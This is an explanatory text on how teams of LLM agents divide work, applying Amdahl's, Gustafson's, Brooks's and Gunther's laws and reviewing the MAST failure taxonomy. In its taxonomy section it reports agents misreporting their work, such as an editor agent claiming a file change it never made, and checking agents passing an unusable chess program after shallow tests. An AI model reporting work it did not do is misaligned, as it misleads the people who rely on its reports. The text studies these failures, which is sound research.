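For the returns feature, the limit is 140/85, or about 1.65. Two agents need 95 minutes. One creates the table and programs the refund while the other builds the form and the warehouse screen, but then one of them still has to write the emails before testing can start. A third agent removes this delay and cuts the time to 85 minutes. A fourth would have nothing useful to do.

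Westrick gives a theorem that, even without an optimal schedule, a team finishes within W/n + S if no agent is ever idle while a subtask is ready. This bound is at most twice the shortest possible time. Amdahl's formula is a coarser version of the limit that uses only the share of the work that agents can do in parallel.

The limit can overstate a team's speedup because it assumes that communication takes no time. It also assumes that a subtask takes equally long whoever does it, so a team could exceed the limit if its members worked faster than the single agent, for instance because their context windows were less full.

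Difficult tasks can have very little parallelism. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks often used to test teams. They classified 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks as a single piece of work or mainly serial. The share was also 98% for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools, and 74% for Terminal-Bench 2.0. In tasks like these, the critical path is nearly as long as the total work, so W/S is close to 1. This may help explain why even the best teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment did only about as well as a single agent on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

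### Order, shared constraints and divided information

An arrow between tasks A and B in a dependency graph means that B must wait for A's output. People also speak of dependencies when A and B can run at the same time but their outputs have to fit together, or when no agent has all the evidence for a decision. The usual dependency graph doesn't show these last two kinds.

An orchestrator can enforce order by holding back each subtask until its inputs exist, but an agent may still use those inputs incorrectly. Chen and colleagues ran several team designs on their own benchmark, whose tasks have several interdependent branches. In a market task, one team running on DeepSeek-Flash produced 48 inspections that should have followed from its earlier allocations, but 39 of them disagreed with those allocations.

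Shared constraints have no natural direction. In the returns feature, the customer's form and the warehouse screen must offer the same list of reasons for a return, such as "damaged" or "wrong size". No arrow connects the two subtasks, and W/S is 1.65 whether or not the lists match. Chen and colleagues mark such pairs with a separate, undirected link, which they call a coupling. A similar problem arose when another team on DeepSeek-Flash assigned bookings for 20 volunteers to one agent and their calendar entries to another. Some volunteers could come in either of two weeks, so either date would have worked if both agents had chosen the same one. The booking and calendar dates differed for 11 volunteers, and still differed for 6 after a correction.

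Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *SquidAgent* that language models usually omit shared names, formats and design choices when they draw up a dependency graph. In their system, the orchestrator writes down shared conventions before the other agents start. This turns a shared constraint into an ordering constraint, because "choose the list of reasons" becomes a subtask that comes before both the form and the screen. This extra step lengthens the critical path slightly and works only for constraints the orchestrator foresees.

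Reciprocal interdependence is even harder to show in a dependency graph. The graph can't contain a loop, because no subtask in the loop could ever start. We could represent the phone app and its server as a series of drafts, each depending on the one before, but we would have to know in advance how many drafts they will need.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) studied divided information with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists developed for human groups. As in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with private clues, the shared facts favor a wrong answer and the private facts together reveal the right one. In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town or a city. The shared facts make the hill look worst, because a mudslide blocks its walking trails and its school lacks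 privacy. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the best choice is the hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

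Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on 65 such tasks. Teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Human groups also have trouble with these tasks. On the three tasks given to people, accuracy was 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for participants who had every fact from the start.

The dependency graph for the evacuation shows four agents reading their facts at the same time, then making one joint decision. This is pooled interdependence, which Thompson considered the easiest kind to coordinate. Adding arrows between the agents would not fix the graph, because an arrow stands for a known output that another agent is waiting for. The agents had no indication that their information differed, so they had no particular fact to wait for.

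### Tasks whose graph is unknown at the start

The returns feature is an easy case because a developer can list its subtasks in advance, which often isn't possible for a mathematical proof. A finished proof may consist of several lemmas, smaller statements that support the main theorem, and a team could prove many of them in parallel. But at the start nobody knows which lemmas will be needed, or even which are true, and finding them can be most of the work. A graph of the finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, so its W/S measures how well agents could divide the proof once they knew its outline.

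Simon compares the search for a proof to finding a way through a maze, where signs of progress show which paths to keep following. He illustrates how much such signs help with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search has to try half of the 100<sup>10</sup> combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 10 × 50 = 500 trials.

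The clicks also make each dial a separate subtask. The blind search is easy to divide too, because agents can try different combinations without talking to each other, but a million agents would still have to try about 50 trillion combinations each. A task can therefore be highly parallel and still be out of reach for any realistic team.

The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems, TDAG and Flow, that change the task graph in response to intermediate results. The critical path of such a graph is only an estimate until the work is finished.

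The formula for the speedup limit uses a fixed amount of work, but the work in a search can depend on luck and on how many agents search at once. Suppose that exactly one of 60 archives holds a document and that checking an archive takes five minutes. The graph has 60 nodes and no arrows, so W is 300 minutes, S is 5 minutes and the limit on speedup is 60. But a single agent stops when it finds the document, which takes 30.5 checks on average, or 152.5 minutes. Sixty agents finish in five minutes, so the average speedup is only about 30, and they do almost twice as many checks as the single agent.

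Bugs that hide other bugs cause the opposite problem. Suppose a program has ten bugs, each of which takes ten minutes to fix and crashes the program before it reaches the next one. Ten agents that run the program all see the same crash and work on the same bug. The graph is a chain, though nobody can see that at the start. W and S are both 100 minutes, so ten agents finish no sooner than one.

If the ten bugs are in separate parts of the program and someone writes tests that run each part alone, the agents can see all ten bugs at once. S then falls to ten minutes, plus the time to write the tests. The agents had to fix the bugs in sequence only because of how they looked for them, since no fix depended on another.

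### How much depends on the chosen division

Classic research on organizations assumed that the work and the available technology determine interdependence. Raveendran and colleagues describe how later researchers came to see it as partly a choice, and Parnas's example strongly supports this view. Dividing a program by steps and dividing it by information hiding could produce identical running programs, but the division by steps requires much more agreement between the programmers.

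Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, give a formula for comparing divisions of the same task:

score = critical path + α × (total cost of cut dependencies)

The critical path now includes waiting, because each agent does its subtasks one at a time. A dependency is cut when its two ends belong to different agents, and α sets how much the communication across cut dependencies counts. Suppose each cut dependency in the returns feature takes ten minutes of communication and α is 1. With one agent there are no cuts, and the score is 140. The two-agent schedule above has four cuts, and its score is 95 + 40 = 135. With three agents there are six cuts, and the score is 85 + 60 = 145, which is worse than with one agent. The score is better for comparing divisions than for predicting time, because it adds up all the communication time even when some exchanges could happen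 at once.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 18 Python projects, using GPT-5-mini throughout. All the designs in the table started from the same outline of each project.

| Division of the project | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Closely linked files grouped together | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

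On the same projects, grouping linked files did better than using one agent per file on all three measures. Some of the difference may come from scheduling, because the grouped design also made agents wait until the files they depended on were complete. The grouped design beat the single agent while using less time and money, so extra spending can't explain its gain over the single agent. It is unknown whether stronger models would benefit as much.

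Some interdependence remains no matter how we divide a task. If almost every file in a project depends on almost every other, Yang and colleagues' method puts them all in one group, and the work becomes sequential again. In Minecraft, an agent can't craft a wall before the materials are in the grid, however the roles are assigned.

By contrast, agents often depend on each other for information only because it was divided among them. The evacuation involves only 11 facts, and one agent could read them all. Information has to stay divided only when something prevents one agent from reading all of it, such as privacy rules or more text than a context window can hold.

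## Amdahl's law and Brooks's law applied to teams of agents

Amdahl's law (1967) and Brooks's law (1975) both explain why extra workers help less than people expect. Amdahl's law covers processors, which cannot share every part of a job, and Brooks's law covers programmers, who lose time to training and communication. Researchers have begun to test both laws on teams of agents.

### Amdahl's law

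In the 1960s, some computer designers hoped to build much faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) argued that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping, such as managing data, and apparently had to run one after another. A special-purpose machine might halve this share but probably could not cut it by two-thirds. Even if everything else ran in parallel, such a machine could be only about five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

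Amdahl's article has no equations, but the usual formula is easy to derive. Suppose one agent needs an hour for a task, and p is the parallelizable fraction, the share of the work that different agents can do at the same time. The rest, 1 − p, takes a team just as long as it takes one agent. N agents divide the parallel part evenly and finish it in p/N hours. The team therefore needs (1 − p) + p/N hours, and its speedup is

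S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.9, for instance, five agents need 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 hours, so they are 1/0.28 = 3.57 times as fast as one.

| Parallelizable fraction p | Speedup with 5 agents | With 20 agents | With unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that the task stays the same size, that all agents work equally fast, and that messages and merging take no time. Amdahl expected real machines to be less efficient. He estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance.

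The formula also assumes that nobody else works during the serial part, which often isn't true. The critical path of the online returns feature took 85 of its 140 minutes. If we count those 85 minutes as serial, p is 0.39, and two agents should need 112.5 minutes. They need only 95, because one of them can build the customer's form while the other works on the critical path.

Amdahl's law limits a team's speedup but doesn't address whether its results are correct. Suppose one agent takes 60 minutes and succeeds on 80% of tasks, while a team takes 30 minutes and succeeds on 30%. The team has a speedup of 2. But if someone checks every result and restarts the failures, the team takes 100 minutes on average to produce a correct result, while the single agent takes 75. A slow team can still be worth using if it solves tasks that one agent cannot.

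### Gustafson's reply

In the 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, which limits the speedup to about 110 to 200 under Amdahl's formula. But *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

The explanation is that the simulations had grown along with the machine. People who get a faster computer usually don't run the same simulation in less time. They choose a finer grid or simulate more steps, and this adds almost entirely parallel work. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant instead of the size of the task. If a team spends a share s of its time on serial work, its scaled speedup is

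scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × N

For five agents and s = 0.1, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. This is consistent with Amdahl's formula because s is a share of the team's time, while Amdahl's serial share is a share of one agent's time. If the team takes an hour, a single agent would need 4.6 hours for the same task, and only 0.1 hours of that, or 2.2%, would be serial. Amdahl's formula with a parallel share of p = 0.978 also gives 4.6. Gustafson argued that larger tasks tend to have a larger p.

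This holds for agents only if the serial part stays the same as the task grows. Suppose each agent on a team spends 30 minutes researching the market in one country, and an orchestrator then takes two minutes to add each report to a summary. A single agent doing both jobs would take 32 minutes per country. For N countries and N agents, the speedup is 32N / (30 + 2N), which is 4 for five countries and 12.3 for fifty. The speedup can never reach 16, because the orchestrator's work grows with every report.

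Some teams get more done in the same time when agents are added. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 built software libraries using a system that detects conflicting edits as soon as an agent writes a file. As the maximum number of engineer agents rose from two to eight, test scores improved at every step, running time stayed about the same, and cost grew in proportion to the number of engineers. Amdahl's law measures how much sooner the work finishes, so by that measure the extra agents brought no benefit.

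*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Gustafson's idea to people who work with agents. In its model, the serial part is the work that is new enough that a person has to think it through. Adding agents therefore doesn't make a novel project finish much sooner, but it allows more routine tasks to be done in the same time.

### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his experience with large software projects at IBM to argue that people and months are interchangeable only in jobs like picking cotton, where the workers don't need to communicate. Managers at the time planned such software projects in man-months, as if ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten.

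At the other extreme, some work cannot be divided. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned". Many software tasks are similar because programmers have to find and fix bugs in sequence. This limits speedup in the same way as the serial part in Amdahl's law.

Most programming falls between these extremes, and adding people creates extra work. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication can grow faster. If every part of the job needs separate coordination with every other part, n workers need n(n − 1)/2 channels, as in a decentralized team of agents, so four workers need six times as much communication as two.

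Brooks shows the effect with a job that should take three programmers four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months now remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced programmers spends a month training them, which leaves two people on the job. At the end of that month, more than seven person-months remain for five people, who also have to divide the work again and test it for longer. They finish about as late as the original three would have. Brooks's summary, which he admits is an outrageous oversimplification, is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

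Later evidence from human teams supports a weaker claim than Brooks's law. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), Gote and colleagues studied more than 200 GitHub projects in 2022 and found that developers' productivity fell as teams grew. Brooks's law requires added people to reduce the team's total output, which can still rise when output per person falls.

### What changes when the workers are copies

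Copies of one model have the same knowledge of programming languages and tools, so a new copy needs no technical training. It does need context, such as the goals, the plan and the current state of the code, but it can usually get this by reading, without taking up an experienced colleague's time.

Suppose the programmers in Brooks's example are agents and the months are hours. Two new agents join after two hours and spend ten minutes reading the project's files. The three original agents complete half an agent-hour of work in that time. The remaining 8.5 agent-hours take five agents 1.7 hours, so the team finishes after 3 hours and 52 minutes, just within the four-hour deadline. Without help, the original three would finish after five hours. The new agents save time unless redividing the work, exchanging messages and merging the results take more than about 5.7 agent-hours.

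The number of tokens used for context still grows with every agent, because each copy has to read the same files. A new agent also lacks any information that was never written down. If an agent rejected a simple design because of a bug it found an hour ago, the reason may exist only in that agent's context. A new copy might then choose the rejected design.

Brooks's team lost a month to its human newcomers, but a new agent's empty context can be an advantage. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had single agents work on three large programs for 8 to 12 hours, until their scores were rising only slowly. They then either resumed the old session or started a new one on the same code and cleared its context every three hours. In all six comparisons, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent with the fresh context was ahead over the first hour.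 In one comparison, the resumed agent spent an hour checking the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same number of tests. The final scores were close in the other five.

Brooks's formula for communication also applies to copies of a model. They read quickly, but every message uses tokens and fills part of a context window. Suppose each agent sends a 300-token update to all the others in every round. Five agents would together read 6,000 tokens per round, and twenty would read 114,000. With twenty agents, 60 rounds of updates would fill about a third of each agent's one-million-token window. An orchestrator can reduce the number of channels, but it then has to read the updates itself.

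Two of Brooks's other conclusions apply unchanged to agents: sequential constraints determine how many months a project needs, and the number of independent subtasks determines the largest useful team.

### Gunther's law and teams that slow down

In Amdahl's formula, each additional agent helps less than the one before but never does harm. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes a formula that can also represent a team that gets slower as it grows. It is called the Universal Scalability Law, and it compares the throughput of N agents, the work they complete per hour, with that of one agent:

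C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ is contention, which is waiting for something that only one agent can use at a time, and κ is the cost of keeping agents' copies of the same data consistent. The κ term grows with the number of pairs of agents, and Gunther compares it to Brooks's law. If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with σ = 1 − p.

Suppose each agent works on a change for 27 minutes and then takes 3 minutes to merge it into the shared code. Only one agent can merge at a time, so σ = 3/(27 + 3) = 0.1. Suppose also that each merge takes 18 seconds longer for each additional agent in the queue, because there are more changes to reconcile. Those 18 seconds are a tenth of the normal merging time, so κ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

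| Agents | Throughput if merges always take 3 minutes (κ = 0) | Throughput if merges slow down (κ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 2.99 |
| 40 | 8.16 | 1.95 |
| 90 | 9.09 | 1.00 |

With ten agents in the queue, each merge takes 5.7 minutes, so all ten merges take 57 minutes. Including the 27 minutes of work, the team needs 84 minutes to produce ten changes. One agent would produce 2.8 changes in that time, so ten agents have 3.57 times the throughput.

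The throughput is highest at

N* = √((1 − σ)/κ)

which is 9.5 here, so the best team has nine or ten agents. At (1 − σ)/κ, or 90 agents, the team completes no more work than a single agent. If reconciling took a quarter as long, κ would be 0.0025 and the peak would move to 19 agents.

Gunther proves that the formula gives the throughput in an unfavorable case, when all the agents join the queue at the same moment. A good schedule can do better. If every merge takes three minutes and ten agents merge in different three-minute slots, no agent waits, and the team has ten times the throughput of one agent instead of 5.26 times. The values of σ and κ have to come from measurements, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing the law on agents to future work.

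*CoAgent* (2026) reports that contention can remove almost all the speedup from running agents in parallel. Databases often prevent conflicts with locks, which make a program wait while another uses the same data. A database program usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while the model generates text. On tasks where agents needed the same data, teams with locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents that worked one after another.

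Agents can also work without locks and check for conflicts at the end. An agent has to discard its work and start again if another agent has changed something it read. Such teams ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents working in sequence, and the retries raised token use to 1.83 times the sequential level. Agents are especially prone to these conflicts because they often search a whole collection of files to find a few relevant lines.

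### Twenty subtasks with known dependencies

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran the most direct test of Amdahl's law on agents. They used three small Python projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each project had 20 functions in separate files, with exact descriptions and tests the agents could run.

Each project had three versions with different dependencies. In the highly parallel version, two of the 20 functions formed a chain and the other 18 were independent. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial one. The parallelizable fraction p was therefore 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Teams had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each combination ran five times. The agents worked in rounds, and at the start of each round they all received a list showing which agent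 had each subtask and which subtasks were complete.

In Experiment 1, a program assigned every subtask in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. The median speedup over all runs was 1.36. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel projects and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. Even on the highly parallel projects, the typical speedup was only 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's limits, which range from 1.82 for two agents to 3.57 for five. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, since Claude's results alone were not significantly below the limits.

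The projects would have allowed higher speedups than Amdahl's formula gives. If all subtasks take equally long, one agent could complete the ten-step chain of the mixed version while four others share the ten independent functions. The team would then be twice as fast as one agent, compared with 1.67 times as fast under Amdahl's formula. The lower figure applies if the agent with the chain also does a fifth of the independent functions, for a total of 12 of the 20 subtasks.

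Messages from one run with Gemini 3 Flash suggest that the program did divide the work this way. One agent finished its own subtasks and repeatedly offered to take over some of its teammate's, but the teammate finished the ten-step chain and then completed at least two independent functions that the idle agent could have written. Near the end, the idle agent wrote that it would "stand by and cheer them on". In this run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the project.

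In Experiment 2, the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated through messages. The median speedup fell to 0.88, so the typical team took longer than one agent. Some agents started on functions too early, edited a file at the same time as a teammate, or completely rewrote a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.

In one case, three copies of Gemini 3 Flash claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Such conflicts help explain the higher number of failed tests (a median of 19, compared with 4 in Experiment 1). Some of the conflicts may have been attempts that did no damage, because the software's file lock should have blocked a second simultaneous edit.

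Teams that assigned their own work also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents communicated but completed nothing. Larger teams sent more messages. In a team of four Claude agents, one called Dev3 reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was waiting for subtask 5, even though its own message listed that subtask under Dev3.

Self-assignment still helped when one agent was slow. With fixed assignments, the others may have to wait for that agent, especially if it has the chain of dependent tasks. The slowest agent lagged the average by a median of 3.91 seconds per round on the mixed projects and 1.73 seconds on the highly parallel ones. Letting faster agents take over unfinished work saved about a second per round across all projects, but conflicts and negotiation took more time than that.

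Token use followed a similar pattern. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared each team's token use and speed with a single agent's, expressing both as multiples. With fixed assignments, the two multiples differed by a median of only 0.02, though highly serial projects were much more wasteful. With self-assignment, the median difference was 1.17, so a team no faster than a single agent would typically use more than twice as many tokens. Larger self-assigning teams used more tokens but weren't any faster.

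Both experiments leave out work that a real team would have to do. In Experiment 1, the program that assigned the work already had the exact dependencies, whereas an orchestrator would have had to work them out. The agents also reported when they had completed a subtask, and the software did not check that the subtask's tests passed, so a fast run may have left broken functions behind.

The median of 0.88 probably makes self-assignment look better than it was, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that reached the maximum number of rounds and excluded those that kept failing. Self-assignment accounted for all the retries, of which 60 were with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and 5 with Gemini. However, each subtask was only one short function, so messages took up a large share of the effort. Teams might lose less time on larger subtasks.

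Lyu and colleagues found similarly small time savings on much larger tasks with newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to build complete programs, either alone or with permission to start subagents, of which it typically started seven to ten. With subagents, the average time fell from 26.6 to 19.3 minutes on one benchmark and rose from 39.3 to 40.2 minutes on the other. The teams cost more than three times as much as the single agent and scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher. These times measure speedup only approximately, because each run ended when the main agent considered its program complete, and the finished programs differed in quality.

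Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, warn against estimating the parallelizable fraction, p, or the efficiency of coordination, E, from a single speedup. Their version of Amdahl's formula replaces N, the number of agents, with N × E, and they describe it as a rough guide that nobody has validated. For eight agents, the original formula gives the faster benchmark's speedup of 1.38 if p is 0.31, and the modified version gives the same speedup if p is 0.9 and E is 0.18. The result could therefore come from a mostly serial task or from a mostly parallel task with very poor coordination. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to control the dependencies, as Mieczkowski and colleagues did.

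### Teams of up to 32 agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a system for booking movie tickets. All agents ran on Kimi K2 Turbo, and the prompts stayed the same for every team size. For each team they calculated

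tokens per agent = total tokens / number of agents

This figure fell, reached its minimum near eight agents, and then rose. The minimum was at eight for five of the applications and at six for the movie tickets. For the other two, Wu and colleagues put it at about 7.9 and 8.2, which are points on smoothed curves rather than actual team sizes.

Adding agents can lower the average number of tokens per agent without making the team more efficient, so this measure does not show that eight agents work best. Suppose one agent builds an application with 100,000 tokens. If nine more agents each read 1,000 tokens of instructions and then do nothing, the average falls to 10,900. By this measure, the team would be about nine times as efficient as the single agent, although it took just as long, produced the same application and used more tokens.

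A minimum can also appear without any change in how productive the agents are. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of planning whatever the team size, each agent uses 20,000 tokens for its own work, and each reads 1,000 tokens from every colleague. The average for n agents is then

64,000/n + 20,000 + 1,000 × (n − 1)

This is 84,000 tokens for one agent, 35,000 for eight and 53,000 for 32. The minimum is at exactly eight because adding agents divides the planning among more of them but gives each one more messages to read. The calculation does not take into account how good the application is or when it is finished.

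Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures neither quality nor running time. In their experiment, the total number of tokens used to attempt each application kept rising with team size. A useful comparison would also need the share of required features that worked and the time each team took, which Wu and colleagues measured in a separate comparison of team designs.

The proposed design, the Surgical Team Model, is named after an idea in Brooks's book. Brooks wanted large projects to have the consistency of one person's design. He adopted software engineer Harlan Mills's proposal for teams of ten, in which a "surgeon" designs and writes the program. A copilot discusses the design and knows all the code, while the others test, edit documents, build tools or handle administration. If 200 people worked in 20 such teams, only the 20 surgeons would have to agree on the design, which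 would reduce the number of pairs of people who must agree from 19,900 to 190.

In Wu and colleagues' version, a coordinator divides the task among specialists in areas such as architecture, programming and testing. The coordinator passes on results and lets specialists message each other directly only when their subtasks depend on each other. This limits communication, but the arrangement resembles an ordinary centralized team more than a surgical one. Brooks's surgeon handles the whole design and writes the code, so the team does not divide the central problem.

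Wu and colleagues tested the design on five small web applications, using an older model, moonshot-v1-8k. They compared the design with the role-based framework MetaGPT and with a single-agent baseline, Claude Code.

| Comparison | Required features completed | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 23.5 s |
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136.0 s |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 159.7 s |
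| Surgical team, in the comparison with Claude Code | 85.7% | 7,437 | 214.5 s |

The surgical team completed far more features than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. MetaGPT might have done better with the same budget. The surgical team used nearly the same number of tokens as Claude Code, and its advantage was only 3.7 percentage points. It did better on three applications, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. It also took about a third longer on average, mostly because of a single application.

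The surgical team's lead of 3.7 points over Claude Code could easily be due to chance, because the comparison covered only five applications and the team's own results varied by much more than that. On an application for borrowing equipment, it completed 78% of the features in the comparison with MetaGPT and 100% in the comparison with Claude Code.

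## Taxonomies of how agent teams fail

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, MetaGPT completed about half of the required features. This score measures how far the team fell short, but not what went wrong. To find out, some researchers have read the logs of agent teams and sorted what they saw into named failure modes, or recurring ways a system goes wrong. Others have tried to trace each failure to the agent and step that caused it.

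### How researchers built MAST

The best-known list of failure modes is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The work started from 150 traces (complete logs of single runs), which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The traces came from five frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent fixes bugs, AppWorld has agents operate simulated apps such as email, and AG2 was set up to solve mathematics problems.

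Six experts read these traces without a prepared list of failures. They noted whatever seemed to go wrong, compared and merged their notes, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this.

Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. In each of three rounds they labeled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

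κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, but the annotators had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, so new annotators might agree less. On two frameworks that weren't used to develop the definitions, kappa between human annotators was 0.79.

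To label more traces, Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some examples to OpenAI's o1 model. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because most modes are absent from most traces, and the two figures imply that chance alone would give about 74% agreement. The model found 77% of the failures the experts marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were false alarms. It then labeled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

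### The 14 failure modes

The table gives the shares from the third version of the paper. One run can have several labels, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of failed runs. An earlier version gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories, and some later work, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quotes those figures.

| Category | Failure mode | Share | What happens |
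|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | 15.7% | Agents redo finished steps |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Agents don't recognize when to stop |
| | Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Agents violate a requirement of the task |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | An agent falls back to an earlier state of the conversation |
| | Disobey role specification | 1.5% | An agent acts outside its role |
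| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent's action doesn't follow from its reasoning |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | Agents drift away from the task |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent guesses when information is missing |
| | Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts for no good reason |
| | Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | An agent disregards what another told it |
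| | Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent doesn't share something others need |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A check reaches the wrong verdict |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Agents skip all or part of a check |
| | Premature termination | 6.2% | Agents stop before the task is done |

The system design category covers failures that Cemri and colleagues trace to roles, prompts and workflow. In one case, a user asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new five-letter word every day, but the finished program chose from a fixed list of words. When the user ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev wrote one again and added new errors. In another case, an AG2 agent correctly reported that a mathematics problem lacked the numbers needed to solve it, but its partner kept telling it to continue.

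The misalignment category covers breakdowns in how agents exchange and use information. In a case of information withholding in AppWorld, one agent knew which username format the phone app required but didn't tell the supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. In a case of ignored input, agents were solving a problem about a painter who needs seven hours per room and has finished 5 of 12 rooms. One agent answered 14 hours. It then reviewed another agent's solution and agreed that the remaining work would take 49 hours, but still gave 14 as its final answer.

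Reasoning-action mismatch is the most common mode in this category. A HyperAgent agent searching the code found the cause of a bug and worked out a fix, but sent the planning agent only excerpts of the code. Task derailment can happen even after an agent finds the correct solution. An AG2 agent was asked how much a farmer had spent on animals. It calculated the correct answer, $4,500, but then reported the $5,500 the farmer had left.

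Verification failures often involve checks that are too shallow. ChatDev's review phases passed a chess program after checks such as whether the code compiled, but nobody tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents stopped at this level even when prompted to check thoroughly. They also give an example of premature termination, in which a HyperAgent editor reported a change to a file without having made it.

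### Two redesigns of ChatDev

If poor design causes many of these failures, a better design should prevent some of them without a better model. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. They kept the same model, GPT-4o, and tested the changes on 32 small programming tasks.

The first change was to rewrite the role descriptions. The agent in charge of the product had sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early, so the new prompts let only the superior agent end a conversation. They also told testers to look for unusual cases. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

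The other change turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases into a loop. The team could finish only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that all review comments were resolved, or after a maximum number of rounds. The success rate was 40.6%, up 15.6 percentage points from the original design.

These gains are small in absolute terms. The three designs solved 8, 11 and 13 of the 32 tasks, so chance could explain the differences. The loop also let the team do more work, using extra budget that the original design did not get. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, success rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

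A similar experiment with AG2 used 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. With GPT-4, rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%. Dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not significantly better than the original. With GPT-4o, each change added between 4 and 5 points. Rewriting the prompt did at least as well as dividing the work on both models.

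The traces provide stronger evidence that design matters. ChatDev and MetaGPT attempted the same 100 programming tasks with the model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of the ChatDev runs but in only 3 of the MetaGPT runs. Verification was incomplete in 51 MetaGPT runs and 16 ChatDev runs. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures because it has separate testing and review phases.

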